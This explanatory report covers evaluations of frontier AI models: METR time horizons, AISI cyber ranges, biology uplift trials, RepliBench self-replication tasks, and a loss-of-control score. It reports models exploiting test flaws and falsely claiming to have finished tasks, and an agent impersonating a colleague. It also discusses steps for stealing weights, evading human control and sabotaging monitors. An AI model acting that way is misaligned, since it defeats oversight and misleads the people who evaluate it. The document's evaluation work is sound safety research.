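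When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly, but didn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

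The November update extended the range with longer tasks, but these are slow to build. An evaluator who timed three experts on each of 31 tasks that take 40 hours would have to pay for 3,720 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person. A small team might need seven months to collect and check those times, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading models' horizon would grow about fourfold in that period. Estimating the times is quicker but adds the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler measured.

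Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test.

METR has partly moved to tasks on which a model can keep improving its score instead of simply passing. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used only five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments. A speedrun score has no fixed maximum, so it can distinguish two models that would both pass every task in the older suite. But it can't be converted into hours of human work, and a single task gives little evidence of how widely an ability extends.

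For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR had much more internal information for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As tests become less able to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, outside evaluators depend more on what the developer chooses to show them.

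## Testing whole tasks: simulated networks and trials with people

Evaluators calculate time horizons from self-contained tasks, which a model attempts one at a time. A real attack is a chain of tasks in which each step depends on what the attacker found or changed earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, notes that even AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test skills in isolation.

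AISI has also seen models do well on the parts of a task but badly on the whole. GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of the institute's longest single tasks, completed a whole simulated attack in only three of ten attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, describes models that could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid (a small circle of DNA), partly because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

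Models with similar scores on single skills can also differ widely on whole tasks. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol the same single-skill cyber challenges, and AISI later tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack challenges | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 51% |
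| Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed runs | Never solved |

Astra's lead on the network would be hard to predict from the first three rows, where the two models score about the same. This may be partly because scores near 100% leave no room to show how much better Astra is. A long attack also needs planning and recovery from mistakes, which short challenges barely test. The table can't separate these explanations, and the two organisations used different setups.

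Tests of single skills still help explain why a model failed a whole task. To test whole tasks, evaluators mainly use cyber ranges, which test the model alone, and uplift trials, which test people working with a model.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to McFadyen and colleagues. Because AISI deliberately left a route for the agent to find, it knows what each step requires and can measure how far a failed attempt got.

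Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. With pass-or-fail scoring, Opus 4.6 would have received zero, the same as a model that never got past the first machine.

Mythos Preview's attempts also varied widely, which the average hides. Its three successful runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The steps also differ in difficulty, so six more steps could be a small improvement or a large one.

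"Cooling Tower" is a simulation of an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial part.

Evaluators can get around this problem by starting the agent partway through. AISI did something similar in late 2025 by testing models separately on each of the first three stages of a nine-stage range. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest stage but rarely completed the other two.

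AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI reported that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, which the April version had solved three times. But the first solution of Cooling Tower persuaded AISI that a model's capabilities can jump noticeably without a new release. Evaluators should therefore record which version of a model they tested, because the result applies only to that version.

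Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because the agent started with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off a security alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but AISI couldn't say how it would do against stronger defences.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The work took five months.

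The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and the network follows many standard security practices, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems. It started with only that goal and no login details.

The biggest change from the earlier ranges was that AISI had planted no route for the agent to find. A planted weakness may resemble one that the model has seen in training, so the model can succeed just by recognising it. In Zero Energy, the agent had to discover a weakness that the designers didn't know about.

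This makes the range more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because other models succeeded. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break into. AISI also had no list of steps to score partial progress against.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run:

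| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and some news coverage compared that with the five-hour run. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out, this compares building a test with passing one. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

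Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Recording time and cost lets evaluators keep comparing models for a while after success rates on a range reach 100%.

AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. It hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour draws on several abilities that other tests measure separately, including reasoning about evidence, planning the next experiment and remembering results over many hours. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per successful run, about 29 times the cap on AISI's short cyber tasks.

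### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, AISI, 2026). The models also had an unintended head start, because an error in the network's configuration let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They still had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to full control, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. The comparison with The Last Ones is still fairly sound, because agents started inside that network too. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

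Several other features made the range easier or harder than a real network:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security staff watching or responding | Easier |
| One Windows security feature off, because it worked poorly in the simulation | Easier |
| Software updates only from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network, though many real ones are out of date |
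| No internet access | Harder |
| No person steering the agent, and a limited budget | Harder |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way, since it offers fewer ways in but less to search through |

The lack of security staff is probably the most important of these. A defender who noticed the attack could cut off the agent's access in minutes, and would have had more than 15 hours to notice it in a median run. Irregular's tests give no reason to think Astra would stay hidden, because its evasion score was barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Zero Energy provides almost no evidence about whether an agent could avoid people, keep its access or do lasting damage.

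Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The missing staff, the disabled security feature and the head start could explain much of the difference, and the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

Repeating the test doesn't remove these limits, because every run used the same network and had the same configuration error.

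AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance might improve on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range. It also thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

### How an uplift trial works

AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. This omission matters more for biological weapons, where a person has to do the laboratory work, than for hacking, where the agent can do nearly everything itself. Uplift trials measure this kind of help by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

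The researchers decide at random who gets the model. If participants could choose, the most motivated or skilled might choose the model, and the researchers could mistake their effort or skill for the model's help. AISI found in its laboratory studies that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or the more determined novices may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Random assignment avoids this problem because, on average, it spreads such differences evenly between the groups.

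The control group should have whatever the person in the threat model would have without AI, which is usually ordinary internet access. If the control group had nothing, the measured benefit of the model would include providing information that anyone can find with a search engine.

The researchers also have to record which outcome they will measure before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that happened to show an effect. Participants' written plans are the easiest outcome to measure, but a plan that looks good may fail in practice. Successful laboratory work is better evidence, though it takes far longer to collect.

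### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what the researchers describe as the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants worked up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

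An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

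The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and no task used the results of another. Participants had to work alone. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did, compared with five in the internet group.

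| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | AI rate divided by internet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

P is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to the AI group if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

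The result on the core tasks wasn't significant, but that doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval runs from a reduction of about three quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to narrow this range.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which meant they needed about 75 people in each group. The same type of calculation shows that, with the 6.6% success rate they actually saw, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%.

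The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The significant result in the last row of the table deserves some caution because it excludes people who missed too many sessions, and those who remained aren't a random sample. The two groups lost nearly the same number of people, 13 and 12, which makes serious bias less likely. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one of them was more likely to look significant by chance.

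The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on all but one. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests a modest benefit that a count of people who finished everything would not show.

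The participants' conversations with the models suggest why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the internet group's. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

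The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### How models can beat experts and barely help novices

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Leading models outscored expert virologists on it that year. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial using scores on this test and others, so newer models don't explain why the test and trial results look so different.

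According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, but not whether someone could complete a biological attack. In the version the report describes, 172 of the 279 questions include images, so an evaluator who uses only the text questions covers less than half of the test.

AISI found that models had a similar lead on its own questions. A model first beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who got 44%.

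These results are consistent with the trial's. The written tests compare a model with an expert, while the trial compares novices who have a model and the internet with novices who have only the internet. A model could outscore every virologist on the written tests and still add little if novices can't turn its answers into successful work.

A model that does well on test questions may be less useful to a novice. Experts write the questions and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know that the cells look unhealthy, or may leave out the fact that would have identified the problem. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A novice is also less likely to notice a wrong answer, and some skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination, are easier to learn from watching than from reading.

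Poor use of the models may also explain some of the gap, in which case better-trained novices would have gained more. However, heavier users in the trial were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence either way, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the models. Still, the result means AISI's finding that heavier users did better may not hold everywhere.

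Another AISI study falls between the written tests and the laboratory trial. Non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory, using either AI models or the internet alone. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds 4.7 times as high don't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 54% of the AI group would have done so. If 50% had, the AI figure would be 82%. Either gain would be large, so AI seems to have helped novices much more with writing a plan than with carrying one out, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

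### Newer models

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are now more than a year old. GPT-5, one of the newest, was available to participants only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The researchers warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and people's skill at using them will all change.

Some obstacles in the trial will probably shrink sooner than others. More accurate models should make fewer of the mistakes with DNA sequences and materials that held back the AI group's work on assembling DNA. They can't give a novice manual skill, though they may get better at diagnosing problems from a photograph. AISI reported that by mid-2025 models had beaten experts for the first time on questions that combined text with laboratory images.

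AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. It gave no success rates for comparison, so we can't tell how much the model contributed.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or connect the separate stages into one project. A model could also help with those parts, but this trial couldn't detect that help.

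### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Cost and speed | Realism | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Cheap and quick to repeat on each new model | Low, with no physical work and no novice asking the questions | When models answer nearly everything correctly |
| Cyber range | Months to build, then hours or days per run | Good for the model's own actions, but often lacks defenders and real users | When the best models solve it every time |
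| Uplift trial with written plans | Needs participants but no laboratory | Real users, but no test of whether they can carry out the plan | When models or users improve |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | Months of work and many participants | Real users and real physical work, in safer and simpler conditions | When models or users improve |

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026 and published the results 18 days later, while Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after the last laboratory session. Their 153 participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The researchers can't rerun the trial with the same people when a new model comes out, because those participants are no longer novices.

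Evaluators could save money by recruiting only a new group with AI access and comparing it with the internet-only group from an earlier trial. But the new participants might differ from the old ones, and the internet changes over time, so the comparison would lose the main advantage of random assignment.

Negative results go out of date faster than positive ones. A trial in which a model breaks into a network or clearly helps novices remains evidence of danger for as long as people can use that model, whereas a model's failure is only weak evidence about its successors. Developers therefore have most reason to repeat the expensive trials that found no significant benefit, especially after a new model does much better on the cheap tests.

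A repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial would be more informative if its main outcome were progress through the steps, which they recommend measuring because so few novices finish them all. They also suggest larger pilot studies to find out how many people succeed without AI, or a longer trial to give novices more time.

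## Calculating how capabilities combine

Tests like Zero Energy take months to build, and for some harms nobody can safely run a whole-task test. Without one, evaluators have to use separate scores to work out what the whole system could do. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on how the parts relate to each other.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task 90% of the time. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two models.

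Many real tasks allow corrections. If the 99% model notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, so it also reaches 90%. In general:

success = (1 − e × (1 − r))^n

Here n is the number of steps, e is the chance of a mistake at each step, and r is the share of mistakes the system repairs. Better planning lowers n by finding a shorter route, and better accuracy lowers e. Better memory raises r, because an agent that has lost an earlier result can't notice that a new one contradicts it. These pairings are approximate, since repairs also take planning and a careful plan may add steps for checking.

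The table applies the formula to an invented task that starts with 500 steps:

| System | Steps | Mistakes per step | Share repaired | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 1% | None | 0.7% |
| Better planning | 250 | 1% | None | 8% |
| Better accuracy | 500 | 0.5% | None | 8% |
| Better memory | 500 | 1% | Half | 8% |
| All three | 250 | 0.5% | Half | 53% |

Each improvement adds about 7.5 percentage points on its own, so adding the three gains to the starting point gives a prediction of about 23%. The system with all three reaches 53%, and the extra 30 points come from the interaction between them. Such interactions are the simplest reason a system that combines several moderate abilities can be more dangerous than its separate scores suggest.

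The interaction can also be negative, meaning that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. With 100 steps, success starts at 37%, rises to about 61% with any one improvement, and reaches 88% with all three. Adding the three separate gains to the starting rate would give more than 100%. The combined gain therefore exceeds the sum of the separate gains by the most on tasks that a system almost always fails.

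*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that repair matters this much in practice. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. An assistant showed the model each error message until the program ran, and all three attempts produced the right DNA. The model had done worse in simulation, where the researchers suspect it didn't always check its work, although it had the software to do so.

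Agents without such prompting often miss their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

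Evaluators can't take a value for r from this study because it left out runs in which agents repaired their mistakes and succeeded. The study also used a language model to do the classifying. Still, it suggests that keeping a record isn't enough if the agent never checks its beliefs against that record.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total of the corresponding numbers. The models didn't need to plan or know anything beyond the dictionary, so the test isolated their ability to carry out a plan.

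If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

This gives a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or 693 steps at 99.9%. An increase of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy therefore lets a model finish tasks about ten times as long, with the same chance of success. Progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

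The models did much worse than the formula predicts. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may happen because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

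Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, but letting them reason before answering did. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped, but only because the model needs just the latest total in this task.

The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. They got slowly worse at keeping a running total of numbers supplied to them, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. An evaluator who tested only lookup and addition would have missed this decline.

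Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. If each model's accuracy was constant from step to step, GPT-5 was about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%. Newer models have replaced both, and a good score on an artificial task like this doesn't guarantee good work on a real one.

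### Why a curve can mislead

Evaluators often want to predict success on long tasks from results on shorter ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that if an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

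Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this, and some took the slower decline as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half of all tasks and a 5% chance in the other half. Its average success rate is about 19% at 100 steps and 7% at 200. If every task had the same failure rate per step, success at 200 steps would be 19% squared, or less than 4%. The agent therefore seems to improve during tasks, although its chance of failing at each step never changes within a task. By step 100 it has failed nearly all the harder tasks, so almost all its successes at longer lengths are on the easier ones.

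Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same task at two lengths. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. An evaluator who puts accuracy measured on short tasks into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate success on long ones.

Other data don't fit either pattern neatly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, but was 52% on very long ones. The paper attributes the steep early decline to agents persisting with their first mistakes, but this doesn't explain why the decline stopped.

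### What the parts can reveal about the whole

Suppose an attack has five required stages, and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6^5). But success might depend mostly on something the stages share, such as whether the agent set up its tools properly at the start. The same attempts could then succeed at every stage, and the whole attack would succeed 60% of the time. Every attempt could also fail at least one stage, in which case the attack would never succeed.

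A task that requires several stages can't succeed more often than its least successful stage. Its lowest possible success rate is the sum of the stages' success rates (each between 0 and 1), minus the number of stages, plus one, or zero if that result is negative.

| Scores on five required stages | Whole attack, if stages are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on each | 8% | 0% to 60% |
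| 90% on each | 59% | 50% to 90% |
| 99% on each | 95% | 95% to 99% |
| 90% on four, 5% on one | 3% | 0% to 5% |

Middling scores are the least informative about combined capability. One very low score sets a useful upper limit on it, and very high scores on everything set a useful lower limit.

These limits hold only if the model does as well at each stage of the attack as it did in the test, where it usually starts from a clean setup. They also apply only to a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, the 8% becomes a 56% chance of at least one success.

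Some researchers already build risk estimates this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) matches parts of an attack scenario to benchmark scores. Its initial results used only two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, for all the parts, so if a score on either is too high, it will inflate the estimates for several parts.

### RepliBench

AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, applies this reasoning to self-replication. AISI identified four things a model would need to do: obtain a copy of its own weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while evading human control. It broke these down into 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud computing account or getting past an identity check.

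AISI argues that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. Such a model could still fail to connect the tasks, or fail to deceive a real bank because it is harder to fool than a simulated one.

The best of the seven models AISI tested had a better than 50% chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions. A 50% chance over ten independent attempts requires only about a 7% chance on each. If a model had to complete four stages at that level, it would succeed about 6% of the time with ten tries at each stage, but only about 1 time in 50,000 with a single try at each. An agent can usually fill in a sign-up form again, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the security team, which could prevent another try.

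Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up copies that would keep running, and they failed the identity check completely. The identity check failure is less reassuring than the others, because a human accomplice could supply an identity document and AISI expected better image generators to help models pass the check soon.

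The models may have failed some tasks that they were capable of doing. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others refused after noticing that they were in a simulation.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern in results from the third quarter of 2025. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. Those models are now more than a year old, and the Astra models' success against Zero Energy suggests that at least the stages that depend on hacking have become easier.

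### Switching memory and planning aids on and off

Evaluators can measure an interaction directly by testing the same model in four versions: with and without notes, and with and without a planning aid, such as a tool that makes the agent write a plan and revise it after each failure. This is a 2×2 design. The success rates below are invented:

| | No planning aid | Planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 10% | 30% |
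| Notes | 20% | 55% |

The interaction is:

both − notes only − planning aid only + neither = 55 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 15 points

Notes add 10 points without the planning aid and 25 points with it. An evaluator who tested each aid separately and added the gains would have expected 40% from the full system.

The result looks different if the evaluator compares ratios. Notes alone double the success rate and the planning aid alone triples it, so multiplying the two effects predicts 60%, slightly more than the full system achieved. Effects would naturally be expected to multiply when a task requires several independent stages. The 15 points above the additive prediction still matter for judging danger, but they aren't evidence that notes make the planning aid work better. Evaluators should decide whether to add or multiply effects before they see the results.

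Measuring an interaction takes many runs because the formula combines the uncertainty in four success rates. With 50 independent runs of each version, the 95% margin of error in this example would be about 23 points either way, so the 15-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 270 runs of each version, or nearly 1,100 in total. Using the same tasks for all four versions helps narrow the margin.

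The design tests the aids and not the underlying abilities, since a model can plan without a planning tool.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings). A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

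Capabilities correlate partly because newer models are better at most things. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor, so the correlations may be a poorer guide to models released at about the same time. There are also exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models, yet scores on a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test were almost unrelated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that Claude models are often strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

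These correlations matter for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. Suppose a developer has separate thresholds for hacking, biology and autonomy, and a new model has a 10% chance of crossing each. The table compares independent scores with scores that have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a normal distribution:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 |
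|---|---|---|
| Crosses at least one threshold | 27% | 17% |
| Crosses all three | 0.1% | 4% |
| Crosses a second threshold, given that it has crossed the first | 10% | 56% |

If scores are correlated rather than independent, a model is less likely to cross at least one threshold but about 40 times as likely to cross all three. A developer that plans for one crossing at a time could therefore need several new protections at once. The 0.8 correlation comes from general benchmarks, and dangerous capabilities may be less closely related. Still, when a model crosses one threshold, evaluators have good reason to retest it on the others.

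The range of 0% to 60% in the five-stage example depends on whether a single model's successes at different stages occur in the same attempts. Leaderboards don't include that information, and correlation between models doesn't narrow the range.

### Two attempts at a combined profile

*FUSE* tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and separately reports each model's knowledge, its resistance to a persistent attacker over several rounds of conversation, how often it answers harmful requests, and how severe those answers are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge score but were 30 points apart on resistance.

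For some comparisons, the framework multiplies the share of requests answered by the severity of the answers to get expected harm:

| Model | Requests answered | Severity of answers (out of 100) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have nearly equal expected harm, although one answered every request and the other refused some but wrote more severe answers. Claude Opus 4.8 looks safest of the three, but nearly all the requests it didn't answer got blank responses, probably because of a filter outside the model. If it had answered those requests as it did the others, its expected harm would have been 77.2, the highest of the three. That figure is relevant to someone who gets around the filter, while the lower, measured figure is relevant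 to ordinary users of the service.

The severity scores are useful only for rough rankings. The language model grader scored harmful answers 18 points higher on average than three human experts did, and it seemed to give higher scores to models from its own family, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. *FUSE* also leaves out long independent work, so its profile can't show what planning or memory would add.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, went further and produced a single score. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and people can't easily regain it. The researchers used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of behaviour and averaged these into three factors, each between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the factors:

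loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Motive covers tendencies such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability covers autonomy, hacking and knowledge of weapons. Evasion covers recognising, deceiving or disabling whatever monitors the model. The researchers multiply the three together because they think loss of control requires all of them.

One study compared the scores of 13 models with how often each model completed a harmful goal unnoticed in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84, but with only 13 models the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when individual scenarios were compared as well as models, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting which situations will go wrong. In at least one scenario, the agent was instructed to hide a copy of some attack code, so failures there may reflect obedience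 more than the model's own motives.

The correlation also doesn't show that multiplying is the right method, since adding the same three factors might predict failures just as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored the finer interactions between the factors in their formula.

Another problem is that averaging within each factor lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for hacking, while another scores 0.5 for both. Both average 0.5, but if an attack needs both skills, multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. In the actual results, models scored an average of 0.71 for recognising their situation and only 0.21 for sabotaging the monitor. The evasion factor weights these scores equally, even though recognising a monitor isn't enough to evade it.

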